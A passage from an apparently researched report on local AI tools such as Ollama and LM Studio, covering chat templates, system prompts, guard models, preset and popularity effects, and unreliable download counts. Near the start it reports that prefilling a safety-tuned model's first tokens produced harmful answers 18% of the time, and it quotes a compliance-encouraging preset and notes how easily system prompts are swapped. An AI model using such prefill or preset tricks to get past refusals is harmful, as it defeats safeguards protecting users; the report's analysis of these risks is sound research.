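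The usual sign of a mismatched template is poor answers. *Chat templates*, part of the guide to mistral.rs, another program for running models, lists four symptoms: answers are worse than expected, markers appear in the text, long conversations deteriorate faster than single questions, and the model ignores the system prompt or treats it as something the user wrote. Only the last is obviously relevant to safety, because a business might use the system prompt to forbid certain topics.

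Less evidence exists on how a wrong or altered template affects refusals, but Kaya's experiment with forced openings is indirectly relevant. The full-precision Qwen 2.5 almost never complied with the harmful requests on its own, but when the first eight tokens of its answer were supplied, it produced harmful content 18.0% of the time. Whether the model refuses seems to depend heavily on the first few words of its answer, and the template controls the text immediately before them. But Kaya used the models' standard templates throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how often a faulty template causes trouble in practice.

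An Ollama entry can also include an invented earlier conversation. In Ollama's example, a user asks whether Toronto, Sacramento and Ontario are in Canada and gets one-word replies. This is meant to lead the model to answer later questions the same way. An invented conversation could presumably also make a model more cautious or more compliant.

LM Studio users can edit the template through the gear icon beside a downloaded model, although the company says most people don't need to. If a file has no template, the app displays a box for entering one. Ollama users have to look at the Modelfile to see the template, because an ordinary chat gives no sign of it unless it fails badly.

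### System prompt

Many entries have no system prompt. The Llama 3.2 settings printed in Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* do not include one, and neither does the complete Qwen3 8B entry that LM Studio publishes as an example. A user who installs one of these models gets only whatever caution was trained into its weights.

Llama 2's chat version once often came with a system prompt with safety instructions. The Hugging Face page for a repackaged copy, *Llama 2 7B Chat GPTQ*, includes one in its suggested template. In Ollama, llama2-uncensored comes with no such instructions, but its template has a place for users to add them.

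Makers of uncensored models sometimes rely on the system prompt to set limits. Dolphin is a family of models by Eric Hartford, whose method Sung and Hope followed for llama2-uncensored. Hugging Face's *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B* tells users to set the model's tone and rules themselves, and warns that it may otherwise behave in ways they don't want. Ollama's entire default system prompt for this model is "You are Dolphin, a helpful AI assistant," which includes no rules about what to decline.

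Other presets encourage compliance. A Modelfile for a larger Dolphin model on Hugging Face includes the sentence "You value freedom, enabling the user, and complying with the user's requests." Its weights come from a 4-bit conversion by Bartowski. The instructions and the weights can therefore come from different people, and someone who checked only the weights would miss the instructions, which also shape the answers.

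Tests on Swiss court judgments suggest that one sentence in a system prompt can greatly change how some safety-tuned models respond. Adding a statement about the user's job more than tripled Llama 3.1's refusals but hardly affected two newer models. That statement was part of the request, but a system prompt also reaches the model as text in front of the question. The direction of the change is also hard to predict, since a lawyer would expect a professional introduction to make refusals less likely.

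The effect of a preset system prompt is difficult to know without testing it on the model in question. A prompt that favors compliance may have little effect on an uncensored model that already complies, but may make a safety-tuned one somewhat more compliant. Neither Kadadekar's nor Kaya's experiments isolate this effect.

The system prompt is the easiest setting in an entry to change. An Ollama user can replace it during a chat by typing "/set system" followed by new instructions. This limits its value as a safeguard, because anyone who dislikes a cautious system prompt can change it in seconds, whereas undoing safety tuning takes some skill or a download of another model.

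### Guard models

Guard models in Ollama's library, such as Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are separate entries, and far fewer people have downloaded them than the popular chat models.

A guard model in the library does not protect people who run other models. Someone who types "ollama run llama3.2" gets only Llama 3.2. Downloading Llama Guard as well does not change this, because Ollama runs it only on request, like any other model. Some program has to send each question to the guard, withhold the question if the guard classifies it as unsafe, and then do the same with the answer. Running the second model also takes up memory and adds a delay.

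The maker of an entry cannot simply turn on a guard model, a second model that acts as a filter, for everyone who uses the entry. The documented instructions for an Ollama Modelfile cover the weights, sampling settings, template, system prompt, license, sample messages, required version and special capabilities. None attaches a guard model. LM Studio's catalog format has fields for the sources of the weights, default settings and options such as a switch for step-by-step reasoning, but its guide describes no field for a guard model either.

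Neither Ollama's nor LM Studio's documentation of model entries mentions a guard that runs by default. A smaller tool might include one, but that would be unusual. *MOMAT* (2026), which proposes a low-power defense against jailbreaks, describes compressed models on users' devices as typically running without separate safety models or server monitoring. A newcomer with a standard installation should therefore assume that no second model is checking the conversation.

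People who set up a model for somebody else are the most likely to add a guard model. A programmer who builds a homework helper on Ollama can put Llama Guard between the children and the chat model, and the children cannot easily remove it. A person who runs llama2-uncensored alone at home controls both the chat model and any guard, and has already chosen a chat model that seldom refuses.

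## Why people keep presets and follow popularity rankings

Economists and psychologists studied presets long before people could run language models at home, mostly in pensions, organ donation and consumer purchases, where it is easy to count how many people keep an option someone else selected for them. Other researchers have tested how seeing which options are already popular affects people's choices. These experiments concern investment funds, search engines and songs, so applying them to Ollama or LM Studio requires judgment.

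### Pensions and organ donation

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied an American company that offered a 401(k), a retirement account that employees pay into from their wages. Employees originally had to sign up. The company then began enrolling new employees unless they objected, and it chose a contribution rate and investments for them. Participation among new employees more than doubled, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*.

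The preset also shaped how people saved. In a passage quoted by Econlib, an economics website, Madrian and Shea report that the vast majority of participants kept the preset rate and investments. Only a tiny fraction of employees who had to decide for themselves chose that combination. In Madrian and Shea's simulations, the preset could lead to lower total savings after a few years than a plan requiring an active decision, presumably because some people would otherwise have chosen to save more.

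Madrian and Shea did not assign employees to the two rules at random, since everyone hired after the change got the new rule. But it is hard to think of another reason why so many new employees would settle on a combination that their colleagues almost never picked.

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein reported a true experiment in which they asked people on a computer whether they would be organ donors and varied only the form of the question. *In the Literature* (2005), a commentary in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, gives the results.

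| Form of the question | Agreed to donate |
|---|---|
| Not a donor unless they opted in | 42% |
| A donor unless they opted out | 82% |
| No preset, so they had to choose | 79% |

When there was no preset and people had to choose, about four in five agreed to be donors. Making them donors by default raised that share by only three percentage points, which was not a statistically significant difference, while making them non-donors by default cut it by almost half. The preset had a large effect only when it went against what most people wanted. The sample was small, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern.

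The same could be true of models. If most newcomers to a local AI tool would choose a safety-tuned model anyway, preselecting one changes little, but preselecting an uncensored model might change a great deal.

Comparisons between countries show an even larger gap. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, put the percentage of people registered as organ donors in the high nineties in countries where they have to opt out and in the tens where they have to opt in. However, registration does not always lead to donation. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) concludes that presumed consent is one of many factors in how many organs people donate, and recommends investment in the medical services that retrieve and transplant them. Similarly, someone who installs a default model by pressing Enter may never use it.

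### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. Each set compared an opt-in version of a choice with an opt-out version. On average, presetting an option increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices.

The results varied widely around that average. Presets had a significant positive effect in 46 cases, had no significant effect in ten, and made people less likely to choose the preset option in two. By the usual statistical measure, 98% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Someone who introduces a new preset therefore can't count on a gain of 27 points or any other specific amount.

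The effect of presets varied partly by subject. It was larger for consumer choices than for environmental ones, perhaps because people have weaker preferences about what they buy. Picking a free model for a laptop is more like a purchase than an environmental choice, which would suggest a fairly large effect. But users who object to refusals on principle may have stronger preferences than those who just want a chatbot.

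Across four experiments and four pilot studies, White et al. (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, found that presets had a clear advantage when people had to decide quickly and little or none when they had longer. People choosing a model face no deadline, but those who have just installed a program usually want to see it work before reading about the alternatives.

### Effort, endorsement and reference point

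Psychologists usually give three reasons why people keep presets. The simplest is that changing one takes effort. Chile, for example, once required a notarized statement from anyone who wanted to opt out of organ donation. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, changing the preset took only a mouse click, so effort can explain little of their result.

People may also take a preset as a recommendation. Madrian and Shea thought that employees kept the company's preset investments partly because they saw the preset as investment advice. This should happen only if people trust whoever chose the preset, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which presets had less effect on people who did not.

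The third reason is that people use the preset as the reference point for judging alternatives. They tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, so they give more weight to what they would lose by switching than to what they would gain. In one experiment, merely labelling a policy the "status quo" made it more attractive.

Jachimowicz and colleagues tested these explanations by having two trained coders rate how strongly each applied to each study. Presets had a larger effect in studies where the coders saw a stronger implied endorsement or a clearer reference point, by about 0.3 standard deviations for each extra point on either scale. The ratings for effort had no measurable relationship with the size of the effect.

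The ratings are rough because the coders had to infer what participants were thinking from descriptions of the experiments. The result for reference points was also borderline under another statistical method. Few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out, so they were unlikely to detect an effect of effort. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, which covers many other ways of steering choices, found the largest average effect, 0.52 standard deviations, for changes in effort. Both findings could be right if effort matters when opting out requires a trip to a notary but has almost no effect when it takes a click.

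### The dispute over publication bias

A nudge changes the presentation of a choice but leaves every option available. Presets, reminders and labels are examples. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. It also found moderate publication bias. Studies with positive results were more likely to appear in print, which makes the published average too high.

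Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, considered the bias severe and recalculated the averages. They combined two kinds of correction. One estimates how much more likely a journal is to publish a significant result than a null one. The other checks whether small, imprecise studies report larger effects than precise ones, as they will if small studies that found nothing were not published. Maier and colleagues gave more weight to the versions of these corrections that predicted the data best.

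| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected effect | Corrected effect | Corrected, using only each study's most precise result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure, including presets | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Only the row for structure applies to model lists. It covers presets, changes to the effort an option takes, and changes to the range of options. The corrected effect is much smaller than the original and very uncertain, with plausible values from zero to 0.43. Maier and colleagues call the evidence for this category undecided, whereas for information and assistance they found evidence against any average effect. When they used only each study's most precise result, they found weak support for an average effect of structural nudges, with the data about three times as likely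 if there is one as if there isn't.

Critics objected to both averages. The statistics blog Data Colada argued that it makes little sense to average nudges that have so little in common. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues agreed that this variation is an important issue. The Conversation's *Nudge theory doesn't work after all, says new evidence review* reports that some researchers called for Mertens et al. to retract their paper because it appeared to include studies with faked data. The debate continued in September 2026, when Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* returned to the same 212 publications.

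The evidence for presets has held up better in this dispute than the evidence for most nudges. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) made an exception for presets in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, although Goldstein, who co-wrote the letter, had also worked on the organ-donation experiment. Jachimowicz and colleagues had also checked their own data for publication bias. Their method suggested that eight studies were missing, mostly ones with large effects, and adding estimates for them raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. That check is cruder than the correction Maier and colleagues used, which might well give a figure below 0.68.

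The effect of a preset also depends on what people already want. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review from October 2026, cites research in which nudges worked when the person already wanted the option. The pension results don't necessarily contradict this, even though so few employees chose the preset combination unprompted. Most of those employees probably had no firm view about contribution rates or funds, and presets easily influence people who have no view. Many newcomers to local AI tools probably have no firm view about models either.

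### Google, Bing and a ten-dollar payment

The closest evidence from software is *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026), which examines why about 90% of web searches go through Google. People may prefer Google, find it a nuisance to change the browser's setting, never think about changing it, or never have given the alternatives a fair try.

Researchers recruited American desktop users online and installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine each person used. The analysis covers 1,461 people, 96% of whom began as Google users. The researchers randomly divided those Google users into four groups.

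| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches about two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks | 1% |
| Active Choice | Asked people which search engine they wanted and showed them how to set it | 2.5% |
| Switch Bonus | Paid people to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 22% |
| Default Change | Paid people $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 40% |

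In the Active Choice condition, the researchers asked people which search engine they wanted and walked them through the settings, which removed both the hassle of switching and the inattention. Only 1.2% of Google users chose Bing, so most people were already using the search engine they thought they preferred. Allcott and colleagues estimated the cost of switching at less than half a cent per two weeks.

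The difference between the last two groups shows the effect of inattention. Both had tried Bing, but only the Switch Bonus group had to choose again afterwards. The Default Change group could return to Google at any time, and many people didn't. Of those still using Bing two months later, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing. Part of the gap between the two groups arose because more people accepted the two-day offer than the two-week one. After allowing for this with a statistical model, Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine.

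People's preferences changed surprisingly often once they had used Bing. Among Google users who accepted $10 to try it for two weeks, 33% chose to keep it. In a later survey of those who had stayed, 66% said that Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said that they had got used to it. Google's preset position thus kept people from learning whether they would like Bing, in addition to retaining users who weren't paying attention.

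People also varied widely in how much they cared which search engine they used. Paying people $1 to use Bing for two weeks brought its share to 31%, but paying $25 brought it only to 74%. A preset can easily move people who would switch for $1, but it will annoy those who refused $25. In the study's simulations, making Bing the preset in every browser would raise its market share by 39 percentage points. This would cost users the equivalent of $73 per person per year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would fail to switch back. Showing a choice screen when people first install Chrome would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 points.

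Two features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to AI models. Nearly all the participants had used Google for years, so those asked to choose a search engine mostly stuck with their old habit. New Ollama users may never have tried any of the models on the list, so their choices could vary much more. The participants were also paid survey-takers who were younger and better educated than American adults overall, although that may make them more like the users of local AI tools.

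### How popularity feeds itself

A popularity ranking shows each new user what earlier users chose, without preselecting anything. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how this information affects a market. They built a website where 14,341 visitors, most of them young Americans, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked.

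A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers secretly split this second group among eight copies of the site, called "worlds". Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, and visitors saw only the counts from their own world. If quality alone determined success, the same songs should have been the most downloaded in all eight.

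The songs that people liked best when they chose alone rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. In each of the eight worlds where visitors could see download counts, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits than among visitors who could not see them.

The researchers ran this experiment twice, with different page layouts. The first showed the songs in a grid in random order, with the download counts beside them. The second showed them in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) compares the two.

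| | Random order, counts shown | Sorted by downloads, counts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor listened to the most popular song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Chance that a visitor listened to a song of middling popularity | About 7% | About 5% |
| Inequality of downloads (0 = equal, 1 = one song gets everything) | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Every world with a sorted list was more unequal than any world without one. Success also seemed to become about 50% less predictable, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

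The sorted page changed the layout as well as the order, so the comparison does not isolate how much a song gained from being at the top. Other experiments confirm that position matters. *An engine not a camera* (2024) found in an online experiment that swapping Google's first result with the second or third significantly changed what people clicked. When Allcott and colleagues reversed the order of Bing's results for some users, the results they clicked had an average original rank of about five, compared with between one and two in the normal order. People evidently judged the results for themselves to some extent, but the order still had a large effect on what they clicked.

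Following the crowd is often sensible. Salganik and Watts point out that nobody can try everything, so people treat popularity as a sign of quality, and that they also benefit from choosing what others have chosen. Popular songs give people something to talk about, while a popular model has the practical benefit of more guides, more working conversions and more people on forums who can explain an error message.

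Popularity counts become less informative as more people rely on them. *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a later experiment, found that false popularity information weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs overall.

When Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted version with 2,930 mostly older participants, who listened to about twice as many songs each, the songs' success became more predictable. The researchers suspect that trying more songs made good ones less likely to go unnoticed. In the two original experiments, the median visitor listened to one song, much like someone who installs the first model on a list and tries no others.

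### A worked example with two models

Suppose a tool offers two equally good models, A and B, with *a* and *b* past downloads, and each new user picks a model with probability equal to its share of those downloads. The next user then picks A with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose two models, A and B, start with one download each, and each new user picks a model with probability proportional to its download count. If the first user picks A, the count becomes two to one, and the second user picks A with a probability of two thirds. After 100 users, every possible split is equally likely, from 100 picks for A to none. There is about a 51% chance that one of the models will have at least 75 of the 100 picks. If the users ignored the counts and tossed a coin instead, that chance would be less than one in a million.

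An early lead also becomes harder to undo. If A leads by eight downloads to four, one more download for B reduces A's share from 67% to 62%. At 800 to 400, one more download for B makes almost no difference. A's expected share stays at 67% throughout, even though its lead came from luck in the first few picks.

Some users judge for themselves instead of following the counts. Suppose B suits most people better, so 70% of these users choose it, and A again starts with eight downloads to B's four. The table shows A's average share as downloads accumulate.

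| Total downloads | Everyone follows the counts | 90% follow the counts | 50% follow the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 1,200 | 67% | 53% | 34% |
| 1,200,000 | 67% | 42% | 30% |

If half the users judge for themselves, A's accidental lead nearly disappears after 1,200 downloads. If only a tenth of them do, A's share is still well above its natural 30% after more than a million downloads.

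A sorted list could protect the leader even better, because the top entry is equally prominent whether it leads by one download or a million. If half the users judged for themselves and the rest all took the top entry, A would settle at 65% and B would probably never catch up.

### Which causes should carry over to local AI tools

Of the reasons people keep a preset model, the effort of switching probably matters least. An Ollama user can switch with one command and a download of a few gigabytes. Allcott and colleagues found almost no switching cost for a change that takes several steps in a browser's settings. The effort would matter more to users with a slow connection or a full disk.

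People have good reason to rely on someone else's judgment when choosing a model, because comparing models is hard. A list shows a model's size, a line of description and perhaps its downloads, but not which requests the model will refuse. To find out, users have to download several models, give each the same questions and judge the answers, which may differ from one attempt to the next. Pension savers had a similar problem, because declining the company's fund was easier than working out which fund to choose.

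That should make implied endorsement the strongest of the three causes. LM Studio's "Staff Pick" label is an explicit recommendation, and a command to copy from Ollama's quickstart is close to one. Few users will read disclaimers to the contrary. But endorsement depends on trust, and some people come to local models because they dislike the limits that large companies set. Seeing one of those companies' models at the top of the list might put them off.

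The reference point probably matters little on the first day, when a newcomer has nothing to lose by picking a different model. It probably matters more after a few weeks, once the user has learned how to phrase requests for one model and connected other programs to it. The example of the Bing users who stayed because they had got used to Bing suggests that this can happen quickly.

The effect of inattention is harder to judge. A person whose model works well enough has no reason to look at the list again, and a third of search users apparently never reconsidered their choice. When Allcott and colleagues made Bing's results worse, people noticed and rated it lower, but the researchers could not detect a significant loss of users. But a refusal is easier to notice than a poor search result because the user gets nothing. It may prompt even an inattentive person to look for another model, so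 people who often get refusals should be less likely to keep a safety-tuned preset.

Local tools also differ from search engines in that people can easily keep several models. Someone may use the preset model for letters and an uncensored one for fiction. Most users of a preset model could therefore continue to use it, but not for every request. In the search experiment, by contrast, only 6.6% of people made more than a tenth of their searches outside their preset search engine.

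Ollama's library page resembles the sorted version of the music experiment, since it shows download counts and lists the most downloaded model first. LM Studio's catalog is ordered roughly by age, so it helps early leaders less. Models also improve much faster than songs do, which makes older models less likely to stay popular. But Ollama's counts include all past downloads, so a model can stay near the top for years after people stop downloading it.

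Presets and rankings can also reinforce each other. Each time a newcomer copies the quickstart command for Gemma 3, Ollama's download count for that model goes up by one, which makes it look more popular to later visitors to the library. They can't tell how many of those downloads came from people who compared it with other models.

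## What download counts measure

Hugging Face and Ollama both publish a download count for each model. These counts measure requests to a server, so they are only a rough way to test whether model lists affect which models spread. One person can make many requests and an automated program can make thousands, while someone who copies the file from a colleague makes none.

### How Hugging Face counts

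A model on Hugging Face is usually a folder of files, and downloading it once may involve dozens of them, so Hugging Face counts requests for only certain files, which its *Models Download Stats* calls query files. The usual one is config.json, a short text file that describes the model's design. Every request for it adds one download, including HEAD requests, which ask for a file's details without fetching its contents. A program that checks for updates whenever it starts can therefore add a download each time, even though the weights are already on the disk.

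For GGUF models, Hugging Face counts every file downloaded, so someone who copies a whole folder with twenty compression levels adds twenty downloads. The company considers this a minor problem because most people and programs take one file. Counts can also be too low. According to a thread on the company's forum, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero*, a model can appear unused if its folder has no recognized query file.

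Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* states that download figures "are not deduplicated by user". To count the different people who downloaded its models, an organization has to buy an export of the server logs, which covers only its own models. Hugging Face does merge repeat requests for datasets. Its *Datasets Download Stats* states that everything one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes counts as one download.

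Some counted downloads involve no outside user. In the forum thread *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, a member called jodiak reported about 11 downloads of a private model that nobody had used. Hugging Face staff replied that the company's hosted service raised the counter when it loaded a model. That exchange is old, and the company may have fixed the problem since. AI World notes that some users also download a model repeatedly to make it look more popular.

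Even all-time download totals can fall. Another forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), reports that the total for a small Qwen 3.5 model fell from 19.7 million on 8 June to 18.0 million on 13 June. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total fell 10.4% over the same five days. Hugging Face called this a known issue that its staff were working on.

### Two ways of cleaning up the numbers

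Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal logs, so they could apply corrections that outsiders can't. They used three of these corrections to produce the ranking that lmstudio-community leads.

1. **One download per user per day.** A person who restarts a program ten times in an afternoon counts once. An automated test that runs every night still adds 365 downloads a year.

2. **At least 200 downloads in total.** This removes models that hardly anyone except their makers has used. It cuts the number of models by more than half but keeps 97.6% of all downloads.

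3. **Only models less than a year old.** A download counts only if it comes within a year of the model's creation. The reason is that old software goes on fetching old models. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running models on servers. Whenever its programmers change the code, automated tests download OPT-125M, a tiny model that few people now use for anything else.

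The third correction matters most for uncensored models. It would remove OPT-125M from the recent figures, but also every real user of an older model. Most of the uncensored models in Ollama's library date from 2023 or 2024, so the correction would exclude all of their 2026 downloads, along with those of Llama 3.1.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) relies mostly on public figures and uses a looser definition of a download. It covers about 1,500 leading language models and counts any request to the server that hosts a model's files, whether from a person or a program. To limit distortion, it excludes days on which a model's downloads were far outside their normal range. This filter covers only data up to 10 July 2025, so a later burst of automated downloads would still be in the totals.

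Lambert and Brand acknowledge that automated tests, bots and repeat downloads inflate the counts, especially for small models. They note that counts can also be too low, because a company that downloads a model once and runs it on its own servers counts once, however many employees use it. The same happens when a cloud provider serves many customers from one stored copy. They think the broad trends hold because other measures of use move with Hugging Face downloads. That is reasonable for their main question, whether Chinese models have overtaken American ones, since the gap was 428 million downloads by March 2026. Uncensored models have far lower counts, so the same errors could make those counts unreliable.

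Hugging Face (2026) reports that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for the 2,875 models that were in the top 200 in at least one week over five years. Hugging Face seems to have confused the two groups, which would make downloads look far more concentrated than they are.

### What a pull on Ollama includes

Ollama shows a pull count for each entry in its library, but doesn't explain beside the number what it counts as a pull. Each entry has only one count, although it can have more than a hundred tags. For example, Ollama's *notus:7b-v1-q6_K* page, which covers a compressed 6-bit version of a little-known chat model, shows 510,200 pulls, the total for all 18 Notus tags. People outside the company can't tell how many of those pulls were for the 6-bit version.

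A pull doesn't have to involve weights. Ollama's library page of 9 May 2026 includes models that run only on the company's servers, such as GLM-4.7, which had 517,900 pulls. Gemini 3 Flash, a closed Google model whose weights nobody can download, had 570,300. Ollama must therefore be counting some smaller request, perhaps the one for the short file that describes an entry.

If so, checking for a new version may count as a pull too. Docker, which distributes packaged software through a similar kind of registry, lists downloads and version checks in separate columns in *Insights and analytics*. Ollama does not publish this breakdown.

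Plenty of programs could be making these requests. Tunguz, an investor who knows Ollama's founders, mentions 65,000 applications and integrations that run on Ollama. The third most pulled entry in May, with 68.9 million pulls, was nomic-embed-text, which cannot chat. It turns passages of text into lists of numbers so that software can search the passages by meaning. Most people who have it probably got it because a document-search program required it.

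### A floor under the counts

Popularity usually has a long tail, in which a few items are very popular and most have hardly any users. About half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads. Ollama picks the models in its library, which should shorten the tail, but in May 2026 the library had almost no tail. Among the entries that Ollama had not updated for at least a year, the lowest download count was 187,200.

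The lowest counts also follow the number of tags. The table shows the least pulled of these older entries at several tag counts.

| Number of tags | Least pulled entry | Pulls on 9 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Command R7B Arabic | 187,200 |
| 9 | Tülu 3 | 361,100 |
| 13 | Sailor2 | 384,400 |
| 17 or 18 | Open Orca Platypus2 | 482,400 |
| 33 | Yarn Mistral | 850,900 |
| 49 | ShieldGemma | 864,300 |
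| 64 to 84 | WizardLM | 824,800 |

Many other entries had pull counts just above these minimums. Sixteen of the 35 entries with 17 or 18 tags had between 482,000 and 537,000 pulls. They include Notus, with 510,200, and DuckDB-NSQL, which turns questions into database commands, with 498,800. Eleven of the 13 entries with 33 tags had between 850,000 and 990,000 pulls, including Llama Pro, with 856,000.

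People have no reason to prefer a model because it comes in more compression levels. A program that requests every tag of every entry in the library would produce this pattern, because each tag adds to the entry's total. Someone might run such a program to copy the library, index it or scan it for security problems. The floor of automated pulls is inferred from the published numbers, and Ollama has not confirmed it.

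Earlier figures strongly support this. Ollama's search results for "llama" and its list of Dolphin models, both from December 2025, show download counts for some of the same entries less than five months before the later counts.

| Entry | Tags | December 2025 | 9 May 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 33 | 119,000 | 934,800 | 815,800 |
| Llama Pro | 33 | 81,700 | 856,000 | 774,300 |
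| Llama 2 Chinese | 35 | 189,400 | 998,200 | 808,800 |
| DolphinCoder | 35 | 141,100 | 940,100 | 799,000 |
| TinyDolphin | 18 | 194,500 | 682,000 | 487,500 |
| MegaDolphin | 19 | 58,600 | 538,700 | 480,100 |

A safety filter, a Chinese chat model and an uncensored coding model all gained about 800,000 pulls in the same few months. Three more entries with 33 to 35 tags gained between 795,000 and 803,000. A change in users' tastes would not produce such similar gains. Every entry in the table gained 23,000 to 27,000 pulls per tag.

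MegaDolphin was downloaded 480,000 times in one winter, but it is very unlikely that so many people tried to run it. With 120 billion weights, it needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has, even at 4 bits, and much better models were available.

The burst is visible in Notus's download count, which was 164,900 in a copy of Ollama's *notus:7b-v1-q5_K_M* saved in February 2026 and 331,600 in a copy of *notus:7b-v1-q4_K_M* saved in March. The count had reached 510,200 by 9 May and was the same in a copy saved in June, so the burst had probably ended by then.

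### Entries that don't fit

BakLLaVA, an early model that can read images, has 17 tags and had 842,500 pulls, about 350,000 more than expected from the floor. It may have had that many real users, since few local models could read images when it came out. That explanation works less well for DeepCoder, which had 864,400 pulls with nine tags, or for a small text-search model that had 841,900 with three. Some other automated program may have pulled these entries more often than others.

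Xwin-LM is an exception in the other direction. With 80 tags at 25,000 pulls each, it should have had about two million pulls, but it had 902,600. WizardLM, with 73 tags, had fewer pulls than Llama Pro, with 33. The floor evidently rises with the number of tags up to about 33 and then levels off. Perhaps the program stopped after a set number of tags for each entry.

New entries don't show a minimum number of pulls. A week after Ollama last updated it, IBM's Granite 4.1 had only 55,300 pulls, despite having 46 tags. This fits a burst of pulls earlier in the year better than a program that runs all the time.

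The entries that run only on Ollama's servers don't follow the rule at all, since many have one tag and about 500,000 pulls. They also seem to have had bursts of pulls. Ollama's list from about a week later covers only 20 entries, but it shows that GLM-5, GLM-5.1, MiniMax M2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Nemotron 3 Super had each gained roughly 600,000 to 750,000 pulls. Kimi K2.6, a similar model, gained 15,500 over the same week.

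Download counts can therefore fairly be described as a floor for older entries with downloadable weights, which include all the uncensored ones, but the floor is only approximate for any single entry.

### Guard models and uncensored models without the floor

Subtracting the floor from an entry's pull count gives a rough idea of how many pulls came from the entry's own appeal. A floor of 850,000 pulls is suitable for entries with 32 or more tags, and 500,000 for those with 17 to 19.

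The subtraction removes most of the guard models' pulls. Llama Guard 3 falls from 934,800 to about 85,000, and ShieldGemma from 864,300 to about 14,000. This removes slightly too much, because even the least popular entries had some real users before the burst. Llama Guard 3 had 119,000 pulls in December 2025, which is probably closer to the real number. Llama 3.1 had about 900 times as many.

Guard models may protect many people even if they have few pulls, since one programmer's pull may cover hundreds of users. But the raw figure of nearly a million pulls is weak evidence that guard models are common in local AI, because most of those pulls came from the burst.

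The two best-known uncensored entries differ greatly in downloads. Ollama's llama2-uncensored page from May 2024 and its *llama2 uncensored:70b* page from early 2025 give earlier counts for that model. Copies of Ollama's *Wizard Vicuna Uncensored* page exist from about the same dates.

| Entry | May 2024 | Early 2025 | December 2025 | 9 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama2-uncensored | 168,000 | 413,800 | 1.5 million | 2.6 million |
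| wizard-vicuna-uncensored | 54,400 | 185,800 | 284,800 | 1.2 million |

Subtracting the floor leaves llama2-uncensored with about 1.75 million of its 2.6 million pulls. Most of these came before the burst. During 2025 the model gained about 1.1 million pulls, while wizard-vicuna-uncensored gained only about 100,000, so something other than a sweep through the whole library drove llama2-uncensored's growth. Its place in Ollama's old quickstart table may have contributed, and so may a single popular program that installs it automatically. The count on Ollama's page was still 2.6 million in June 2026.

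About 350,000 of wizard-vicuna-uncensored's 1.2 million pulls remain, close to its total in December. Atlas Cloud's *Best Uncensored AI Models in 2026* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells access to models, attributes the 1.2 million to "users who want a reliable uncensored option". Some users surely do want that, but about three quarters of the pulls came in the months when Llama Pro and a safety filter gained almost as many.

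### The uncensored entries against Llama 3.1

Eight entries on the 9 May list have "uncensored" in their name or description. The table shows their pulls before and after subtracting the floor, with the December figures as a check. Dolphin-phi has only 15 tags, so its floor is about 450,000.

| Entry | Tags | Pulls (millions) | Without the floor | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama2-uncensored | 34 | 2.6 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
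| dolphin-mixtral | 70 | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| dolphin-phi | 15 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| dolphin-mistral | 120 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| wizard-vicuna-uncensored | 49 | 1.2 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| dolphincoder | 35 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| wizardlm-uncensored | 18 | 0.61 | 0.11 | no figure |
| everythinglm | 18 | 0.54 | 0.04 | no figure |
| **Total** | | **10.6** | **4.9** | **4.0 (six entries)** |

The adjustment removes more than half of the total. The six entries with December figures had 4.0 million pulls then and have 4.7 million after the adjustment. The difference could come from real growth over the winter or from a floor that is slightly too low for some of them.

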